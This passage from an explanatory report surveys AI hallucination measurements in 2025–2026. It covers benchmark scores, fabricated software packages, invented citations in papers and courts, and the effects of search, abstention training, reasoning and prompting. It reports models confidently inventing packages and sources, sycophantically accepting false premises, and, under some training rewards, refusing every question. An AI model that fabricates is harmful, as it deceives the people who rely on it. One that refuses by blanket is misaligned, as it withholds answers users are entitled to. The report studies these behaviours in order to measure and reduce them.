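Google's models account for most of the change. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon to about 5%. Carbon was only six percentage points more accurate, though its questions were harder. The models differ more in what they do when they lack the answer. Abstentions and partly correct answers made up about 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses and about 36% of Carbon's.

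Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first when the index launched in November 2025, which Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed to its low hallucination rate. A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. It gave fewer wrong answers overall than Claude 4.1 Opus, about 22% against 31%, but it was more likely to make something up when it didn't know the answer, with a hallucination rate of about 69% against 49%.

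This result also shows that hallucination didn't decline evenly across the industry. On 1 November 2026, two of the three models with the highest index scores came from Anthropic, and the model with the best factual knowledge in the comparison had a hallucination rate about six times Carbon's.

### The 4.2% figure

Some press reports give a lower rate for Carbon. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, citing an AA-Omniscience update of 7 November. But on 1 November, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a rate of 11% and its sibling, Gemini 4 Argon, 4%. Voss most likely confused the two models, although a new run in the following week could also have changed Carbon's result.

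Even if 4.2% were Carbon's rate, the model would not be wrong on 4.2% of questions. With an index of 54, a hallucination rate of 4.2% implies an accuracy of about 56%. The rate applies only to the other 44% of questions:

0.042 × 44% ≈ 1.8%

Carbon would then answer roughly 2% of all questions wrongly. With a rate of 11%, it would answer about 5% wrongly (0.11 × 41%). So the headline understates the hallucination rate if Artificial Analysis' earlier figure still holds, and overstates the share of false answers if the headline's own figure is right.

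Other articles make similar mistakes. *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* (early 2026) describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because Gemini 3 Pro would then have answered 54% of questions correctly and 88% wrongly, which adds up to more than 100%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because it has the highest index score. But the index also rewards knowledge, and Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

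A model can have a very low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

### More capable models that fabricated more

In 2025, hallucination briefly seemed to be getting worse. That April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason step by step before they answer. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48% (The Week, *AI hallucinations are getting worse*). The older o1, also a reasoning model, hallucinated 16% of the time (TechRider.ro, *Halucinațiile AI devin din ce în ce mai grave*). *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which testers asked o3 about images they had deleted, and it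 answered 86.7% of the time.

OpenAI replied that hallucination wasn't inherently more common in reasoning models and that it was working to reduce the rates in o3 and o4-mini. Forrest Sheng Bao of Vectara found that OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models hallucinated in summaries at almost the same rates as the companies' other models. But on Vectara's leaderboard, as TechRider.ro also reports, the hallucination rates of several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, showed double-digit increases over earlier versions. It is unclear from the PersonQA figures alone whether o3 had less factual knowledge than o1 or attempted more questions.

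The rise was also temporary, at least for the small models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, mainly because it abstained much more. A large change in a single generation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trend.

By mid-2026, the most accurate models still weren't the ones that fabricated least. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but it was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 as the lowest, at 17%. Voss also quotes Vectara's summarisation leaderboard for July 2026, where GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% and the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 3.3%.

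A model can stay close to a document it is given and still hallucinate often when it answers from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-5.4 at keeping to a document, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which tests answers from memory, was 88%, as high as Gemini 3 Pro's.

### Software that doesn't exist

Queen and Zou found that models still invent software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download and build on. In September 2026, Dasu, Kundu and Tan studied this and related failures in *Refusing the Impossible*. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some, for instance, named a package that was never published, and others asked for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. They added 91 similar requests that did have a solution, to catch any model that refused everything.

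Seventeen open-weight models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each request once. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then classified the answers using a note on why each request was impossible. People also labelled 138 answers, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time about whether the model had hallucinated.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases, the request had a visible flaw and the model gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Only one of the 1,547 answers to the solvable requests was a needless refusal.

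In 66% of the hallucinations, the model confidently fabricated an answer, writing complete code with no warning. In another 19%, it pointed out the problem and wrote the code anyway. These percentages are approximate because the judge and the human labellers agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time.

For example, the researchers asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, several configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to accept or invent, a technique known as slopsquatting. A programmer who follows the model's instructions then installs the attacker's code.

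Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms, but not at recognising packages that don't exist. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all answers to each kind of request. The last column covers JavaScript (npm) and Rust (crates) packages, which are also included in the column before it.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but non-existent software | Non-existent npm packages and Rust crates |
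|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This pattern resembles the difference between rules and arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's work. A model can learn from textbooks why no program can solve the halting problem, but the name "dotenv-vault-lite" gives no sign that the package was never published. The models caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but fabricated an answer to 94% of requests that named a correctly spelled, fictional npm package.

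Dasu and colleagues analyse hallucination by model size, but their results can also be grouped by release year. The average hallucination rate was 78% for the two models from 2023, 63% for three from 2024, 57% for seven from 2025 and 34% for five from 2026. Part of this fall comes from size, because both of the 2023 models are small. Among models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the two from 2026 had rates of 29% and 40%, compared with 56% to 68% for the three from 2025. The trend is downwards, but not every successor improved. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, from 2024, had a rate of 37%, while its successor of similar size, Qwen3-Coder 30B, had a rate of 56%.

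The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of the impossible requests and on half of those for non-existent npm packages and Rust crates. It sometimes avoided a wrong answer by not answering at all, using up its entire output limit on reasoning for 28 of the 361 requests.

The requests were designed to trick the models, and the user supplied the false name in most of them, so accepting it is partly sycophancy. Ten of the 17 models hallucinated in at most 2% of their answers to the solvable requests. The study left out the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it can't refute the progress that Queen and Zou found in some of them. But it shows that the problem remains common in models that companies can download and run themselves, including some from 2026.

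### The claim that models no longer hallucinate

Results from autumn 2026 contradict the much stronger claim, attributed to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that AI models no longer hallucinate. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best AA-Omniscience score, still answered about one question in twenty wrong, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered more than one in five wrong. These are hard questions, and both models would make fewer errors on everyday ones. The claim is closest to being true for academic references in a few of the newest models.

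### Why invented references are still spreading

Even if every new model were better than the last, the harm from hallucination could grow. The number of invented references that reach readers depends on three things:

references written with AI × share invented × share that nobody checks

Suppose the share of AI-generated references that are fake falls from 50% to 5%, while people use AI to generate twenty times as many references. If people check them as carefully as before, twice as many fake references will go unnoticed.

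People may also check less carefully as fake references become rarer. With GPT-3.5, anyone who looked up ten references would almost certainly have found a fake one. If only one reference in 200 is fake, someone who checks ten will find no fakes about 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95). The user learns to trust the model and publishes the remaining fakes.

Some evidence suggests that researchers already check references too little. GhostCite surveyed 94 researchers, of whom 87% used AI tools. Most of those users said they always verified the output, yet 41.5% of respondents copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. About three-quarters of the 30 reviewers in the survey didn't check references thoroughly. GhostCite also found the same wrong title in the reference lists of 16 papers, which suggests that researchers were copying references from one another.

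Several groups have counted invented references in published papers. They drew on international archives, conferences and publishers, so their figures aren't specific to any one country.

- Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.
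- Yian Yin's group at Cornell University checked about 110 million references in 2.5 million papers from several fields. 머니투데이's *논문인데 검증 없이 AI 답변 활용"…'가짜' 참고문헌 14만건 발견* (2026) gives their total for 2025 alone as 146,932. The problem was worst in social-science papers on the SSRN archive, at 1.19%, compared with 0.27% in medicine.
- *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, as Infobae's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían incluir citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that doesn't exist. Applied to the roughly 7 million publications of 2025, that share gives more than 110,000.
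- A team from the United States and Finland found over 1,100 suspected fake sources in half a million articles from January 2023 to March 2026, with a rising share over the period, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*.

The totals are very uncertain. Topaz's and Yin's groups checked similar numbers of references, but Yin's total for one year is about 36 times Topaz's total for more than three years. The two groups used different collections of papers, and Topaz's group counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from four large databases. The estimate from *Nature* may be too low, because it assumes that none of the publications outside the top 100 had a fake reference, and because large publishers have more resources for checking.

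Every study that followed the rate over time found an increase, though the size of the increase is less certain. Language models may not be the only cause, as Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and changes in how databases index papers. GhostCite found invalid citations in 0.89% of papers from leading AI and security conferences in 2020–2024, a period that starts before ChatGPT, and in 1.61% in 2025. So people made some of these errors without a chatbot, but the sudden rise fits the spread of AI tools well.

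Published papers also lag behind the models. Topaz and colleagues put the usual time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so a paper from February 2026 probably contains references from a model of mid-2025 or earlier. The improvement that Queen and Zou measured in September 2026 would not show up in these counts yet. If it carries over to ordinary use, the rate should start to fall in papers from 2027, unless authors keep using older models or growth in use outweighs the improvement.

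Publishers are slow to remove fabricated references that are already in print. At the time of the audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, and doctors' guidelines often rely on reviews. Some editors now catch false references before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of the roughly 100 manuscripts the journal received in January because of them.

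Courts have the same problem with invented precedents, but the available counts are less reliable. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 cases in the United States by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier, but doesn't name the tracker. Since the same article appears to give the wrong hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, its count needs checking against the tracker. In October 2026, Hetzscholdt reported over 2,000 court cases with sanctions, but didn't state which countries this covers. The two figures can't be treated as a trend, because a court can find a fabricated citation without imposing a sanction, and the second count may include courts outside the United States.

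A count of court cases also depends on how hard people look for fabrications. Judges and opposing lawyers who have heard about invented precedents are more likely to check for them, so the number of known cases can rise faster than the number of fabrications. But a single failure can be expensive whatever the overall rate. Voss describes two American lawyers who had to pay more than $110,000 for briefs containing 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations.

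## What do search, abstention training and prompting achieve?

Search tools for language models remove most invented sources, but many claims that cite a real source still have no support in it. Similarly, a search of a legal database would have exposed the 15 non-existent cases in those lawyers' briefs, but checking whether a real case supports an argument takes much longer because somebody has to read it. Abstention training, longer reasoning and better prompts also reduce some errors more than others, and abstention training reduces the number of correct answers too.

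### Search on short questions

A search tool sends queries to a search engine or a document collection and adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model can then answer questions about facts that were rare or missing in its training data.

Search works very well on short questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. GPT-5 got 49% right without search in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, although the two set-ups weren't identical. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so there is little left to improve.

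But SimpleQA suits search unusually well, because each question has one short answer that appears on a web page. People also ask chatbots for explanations that draw on several sources, and then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark to test this kind of use.

### How HalluHard checks a citation

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault had told someone the night before the alleged crime that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model must say whether that person's testimony is admissible. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

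A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. At every turn, the prompt includes an instruction for the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, an automated judge based on GPT-5-mini picks out individual claims and looks for the source cited for each one, opening web pages and PDFs where it needs the full text. It then makes two checks:

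- Does the source exist, and does the answer identify it correctly?
- Does the text of the source support the claim?

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it limits the benchmark to questions whose answers don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

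For programming, the judge checks each response as a whole for packages, imports or functions that don't exist. The rate is the share of responses with at least one such error. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines rates per claim with rates per response.

A true statement with a wrong citation also counts as a hallucination, so these rates are not the share of false claims. GPT-5 has an average hallucination rate of 71.8% on HalluHard without search. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues put the rate for the GPT-5 family at around 1%, also without search.

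To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same questions. The sample is small and covers only one subject. Because the judge differed from the students on support for about one claim in eight, its scores can't establish differences of a few points between models, but the effect of search on research questions is much larger.

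### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues compared two models with and without search. They left Gemini out of this comparison because their judge couldn't open the links its search mode returned, and the open models because their APIs had no built-in search. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
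|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate to just under a third, the lowest in the study. The gain came mainly from research and medicine. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly with search. Both rises are small enough to be chance, given about 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses per configuration, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

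These are models of late 2025, and both companies have since released better ones.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each check failed. With search, Claude's rate of missing or misidentified sources fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Content errors fell by more percentage points than source errors (54 against 32) but by a smaller proportion (65% against 82%). The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the fall in content errors as much the smaller one, which is true only in relative terms.

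The total hallucination rate includes source failures, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the source failures leaves the claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it.

| Research claims | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or misidentified | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Real source, claim unsupported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
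| Passed both checks | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's bad references but barely changed how often it cited a real source that didn't support the claim. For Claude, search also halved the share of claims with this second problem. Fan and colleagues think the models differ because they choose different sources. GPT more often finds research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models can't open from a link. Claude cites many more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. If they are right, Claude does better partly because it cites pages it can read, and a tool that opened PDFs might help GPT more than a better model would.

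The errors that remain are also harder for a reader to catch. A reader can find out in a minute that a paper doesn't exist, but the two students needed around ten hours to check their 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues paid only about $0.11 for the search queries needed to judge ten responses, plus the cost of running the judge model.

Search also can't correct a source that is wrong, such as Microsoft's listing of Kalai's thesis.

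### Mistakes that carry over to later turns

In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes, because each new answer is based on the whole conversation so far.

The repeated references show that this happens, but they may not account for the whole rise. Follow-up questions often ask for more detail than opening ones, and detailed claims are harder to support. The programming results suggest that the type of question matters. The rate fell in later turns of programming conversations because those that started with a request to build something narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case.

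A single-turn test therefore underestimates the hallucination rate for someone who discusses a legal problem at length and overestimates it for a programmer who is refining code. Starting a new conversation is an easy way to stop the model from repeating an invented reference, but it also discards useful context.

### Obscure but real subjects

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates to ask about made-up items and real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

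The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt an answer but not enough for the model to get it right. This fits the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the model's default refusal.

Dasu and colleagues found that models readily write code for packages that don't exist, which seems to conflict with this result. But they tested a different set of models, and their prompts mostly asked for help with a package as if the user already had it. A model may be better at declining a question about an unknown thing than at questioning a request that assumes the thing exists, so good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the other.

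Fan and colleagues expect errors about niche facts to be harder to remove than badly supported citations, because new niche facts keep appearing. Search can help only if somebody has published the fact and the model looks it up. A model that can choose whether to search may not do so if the fact wrongly seems familiar.

### Training a model to abstain

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make hallucination worse. *KARL* (2026) trained models on short factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy improved, even on kinds of questions not in the training data, but the models stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated a great deal.

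The usual alternative gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is fixed. This applies the scoring rule behind Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets to training. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or 75% when λ is 3.

The rule loses some correct answers even when it works perfectly. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions. With a penalty of 3, it declines all ten, which avoids about four wrong answers but also withholds about six right ones. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but someone looking for ideas probably wouldn't.

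Choosing the penalty is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered. The accuracy a user sees is an average over all answered questions, so it is usually higher than the break-even point. For example, suppose a model is certain to get half the questions right and has an 80% chance on each of the rest. If it answers everything, it is right 90% of the time. A developer who wants 90% accuracy might set the penalty at 9, which puts the break-even point at 90%. But the model would then needlessly decline the less certain half, since any penalty below 4 would have met the goal with no abstentions.

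### When training ends in constant refusal

A reward that doesn't penalize abstention can also teach a model to abstain on every question. *KARL* uses GRPO, a common training method in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Early in training, a model may have few correct answers to a hard question. Suppose it gives six wrong answers, which score −1 each, and abstains twice, which scores 0. The average reward is −0.75, so the two abstentions score well above average and become more likely.

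If the model later abstains all eight times, every answer gets the same reward. None is better than the average, so the model learns nothing more from the question, even if it could have found the right answer with further practice. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and proposes a reward that accounts for what the model can answer.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) takes a similar approach with search agents, which look for information over several steps. Its method, AWA-RL, estimates the agent's probability p of answering each question correctly and sets the basic reward for refusing at 1 − p. If p is 0.8, the reward is 0.8 on average for answering and 0.2 for refusing, so the agent should answer. The agent should refuse if p is 0.3, since the reward for refusing is then 0.7.

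A second term adjusts the reward when the agent's refusal rate doesn't match the difficulty of the questions. For instance, in a batch where p averages 0.6, the expected refusal rate is 40%. This term is meant to stop the agent from refusing constantly.

Before that adjustment, the break-even point in AWA-RL is always 50%, which is too low for a question about a drug dose. Because p describes an agent together with its search tool, estimates made with one search engine may be wrong for another.

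### How many correct answers are lost?

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) measured the trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. It trained two small models with different rewards for replying "I don't know". With a reward of 0.3, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B answered 10.3% of questions wrongly, down from 32.5%, and abstained on 41.0%.

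That leaves 48.7% correct. Before the training, the model got 32.5% wrong and so at most 67.5% right. The training therefore removed 22 points of wrong answers and up to 19 points of right ones. Up to 46% of the answers the model withheld would have been correct.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was much better at choosing which questions to decline. When the prompt told it to guess, only about 9% of its extra answers were right. The comparison is rough, because the models and training differ and even a blind guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. But it shows why reports of an abstention rate should also give the share of declined questions that the model would have answered correctly.

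IBM's Granite-3.3-2B reacted to the same rewards very differently:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The reward that usefully reduced Qwen's errors, though with significant drawbacks, made Granite decline every question. Granite's hallucination rate fell to zero, but the model was no longer useful. Both models are far smaller than commercial chatbots, and this collapse may be easier to avoid in a large model. Still, a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

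The same training failed on open-ended questions because the models almost never said "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does sometimes. Developers could first fine-tune a model on examples of abstention, but they would have to choose examples that match what that model doesn't know.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes can help it recall a fact by another route or detect that two details are inconsistent, but they can't supply a fact that is missing from both the model's parameters and its input.

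On HalluHard, turning reasoning on without search lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, much smaller reductions than search gave. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's reduction from reasoning came from law, research and programming, while its rate for medicine rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.0%. DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better than its non-reasoning version, at 76.8% against 75.8%.

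Fan and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning on legal questions. The number of claims in the table depends on answer length, because the judge took up to five claims from each response. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the hallucination rate.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
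| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate improved most between no reasoning and a little reasoning, then rose and fell again as reasoning increased further. Claude's rate hardly changed, but its answers contained more claims at higher effort, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose by 19%. Supported claims also rose, from 637 to 803. The longer answers might help a lawyer who wants as many leads as possible, but would contain more errors to find if every claim had to be checked. The real increase in claims may be larger, since the judge took at most five from each response.

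Once a model is already reasoning, extra computing time therefore makes its individual claims only slightly more accurate, at least for these two models and this subject.

Reasoning can also raise or lower a model's abstention rate. GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer the short questions about obscure subjects much more often than GPT-5.2 did without reasoning, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning reduced abstention. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model detect questions it can't answer reliably only if its training rewarded abstaining on them. Without that training, the extra steps may just produce a better argument for a guess.

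### Instructions to admit uncertainty

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs no training or tools. It can have a large effect on a model that has learned to abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, an instruction to guess more than tripled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but hardly changed the number from o4-mini, which already rarely abstained.

An instruction in the other direction can make a model express doubt that it otherwise wouldn't. When Kim and colleagues added one, about 30% of their two small models' wrong answers moved from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, a label that requires the model to express doubt in only one wording of the question. But the labels don't show how often the instruction made the models decline questions they could answer, because a question answered correctly in any wording stays a semantic illusion even if the model declines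 it in all the others.

Telling a model to say when it is unsure doesn't supply the missing fact. Rewording the question can sometimes recover a fact the model has stored, but Kim and colleagues found that this rarely works for the errors they call confabulations, which are better suited to search.

Asking for citations makes claims easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Every HalluHard prompt asked for citations, and without search most models still failed on more than half of their output. HalluHard didn't test prompts without this instruction, so it doesn't show whether asking for citations affects accuracy.

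Fan and colleagues saw models abstain far more often on short questions than in long, open-ended answers, possibly partly because a model can decline a short question in a single phrase but has to flag the particular claims that are doubtful in a long answer. Someone who needs one fact will probably get a more honest reply by asking for that fact alone.

### The same remedy for different users

HalluHard's results also show that an average can mislead someone choosing a system. With search on, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower average hallucination rate than GPT-5.2-thinking, but programmers would do better with GPT-5.2-thinking, which hallucinated in 15.8% of its coding responses, compared with 29.0% for Claude. Researchers would do better with Claude, which hallucinated in 29.6% of its claims, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

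The company would also have to repeat the comparison after upgrading the model, even if it kept the same search tool and prompt. A new model may choose different sources, abstain more often or write longer answers, and each of these changes the rate. Changing the search tool could matter as much. If the search provider let models open PDFs, for example, GPT's disadvantage on research questions might shrink or disappear without any change to the model.

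## How is measurement built into ongoing evaluation?

Each new version of a model can hallucinate at a different rate, so someone has to keep rerunning the tests and checking the results against real use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do some of this, but they publish different parts of the results.

### The evaluation cycle

A complete cycle has seven steps:

1. Testers keep a fixed set of questions so that they can compare models over several years.
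2. They also keep a hidden set and regularly replace its questions, because a model may have learned the fixed ones in training.
3. They run both sets on every candidate model, with the settings that users will get.
4. They rerun the previous version with the same judge and compare the two.
5. Managers decide whether to release the candidate, ideally using limits they set before seeing the results.
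6. After the release, reviewers check a random sample of real conversations.
7. Testers turn the failures they find into questions for the next candidate.

Evaluators need to rerun the previous version when they test a new model, even if they already have its old score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the report that accompanies a new model), warns against comparing safety scores from different cards because the company's graders, datasets and policies change. If a stricter grader scored only the new model, that model would seem worse than the previous version.

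Checking a random sample of conversations can also reveal errors that user complaints miss. Complaints are an easy way to find failures, but users report only the errors they notice, and a confident fabrication gives them no reason to check. If complaints fall, errors may have become rarer or just harder to spot.

Deciding whether to release a model takes judgment even when the tests are good. OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT even though it did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. Online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy. A developer could face the same choice with hallucination if a candidate model fabricated more in laboratory tests but not in a trial with users.

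### OpenAI's tests on realistic prompts

The August card describes three sets of prompts for measuring hallucination. One represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. Another contains conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. The last contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An LLM judge with web access looks for factual errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim.

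GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates over 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate, and it warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use.

The announcement of the previous model, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), gives less detail. It reports that in internal tests the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. The post gives only these reductions, not the rates themselves, so a cut of 52.5% could take a rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

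"Fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous, because a model can make fewer false claims just by making fewer claims. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter than its predecessor's. A chart from the GPT-5 release in 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows how much this can matter. It gives absolute rates for real ChatGPT traffic:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
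|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By these figures, GPT-4o made about 1.01 incorrect claims per response and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a 38% reduction. The share of claims that were false fell by only 26%, from 12.9% to 9.6%, because gpt-5-main also made fewer claims overall. An announcement could accurately cite either reduction.

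The reductions from successive releases can be combined only if OpenAI used the same prompts and judge each time, and if the old model in each comparison was identical to the new model in the one before. The last condition probably fails, since OpenAI compares each new model with the latest version of its predecessor, which may have changed since its release. VentureBeat reported a cut of 26.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant, and multiplying what remained after each of the three releases gives 0.732 × 0.475 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14. The implied 86% reduction in hallucinations on high-stakes questions is therefore probably not valid.

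### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic tests for several kinds of dishonesty separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which concern material given to the model. It also tests whether the model challenges false premises and whether it gives in under pressure. Mythos Preview did better than every earlier Claude model on nearly all these measures.

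Reporting the results separately can reveal weaknesses that an overall score would hide. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8% on two measures of input hallucination, where a higher score is better, but it pushed back on only 77.2% of false premises. At that rate, more than a fifth of users who start from a mistake, such as asking about a package that doesn't exist, would not be corrected.

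Summaries of these cards can be much vaguer. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A customer choosing between the two models would need to know which kind of hallucination improved and by how much.

Hallucination rates may also depend on which configuration Anthropic tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released under two names, with additional safeguards in Fable. Those safeguards mainly restrict dangerous tasks in fields such as biology, so they may make little difference to ordinary factual questions. But some tests count a refusal as an abstention, so the two products could get different hallucination rates on biology questions.

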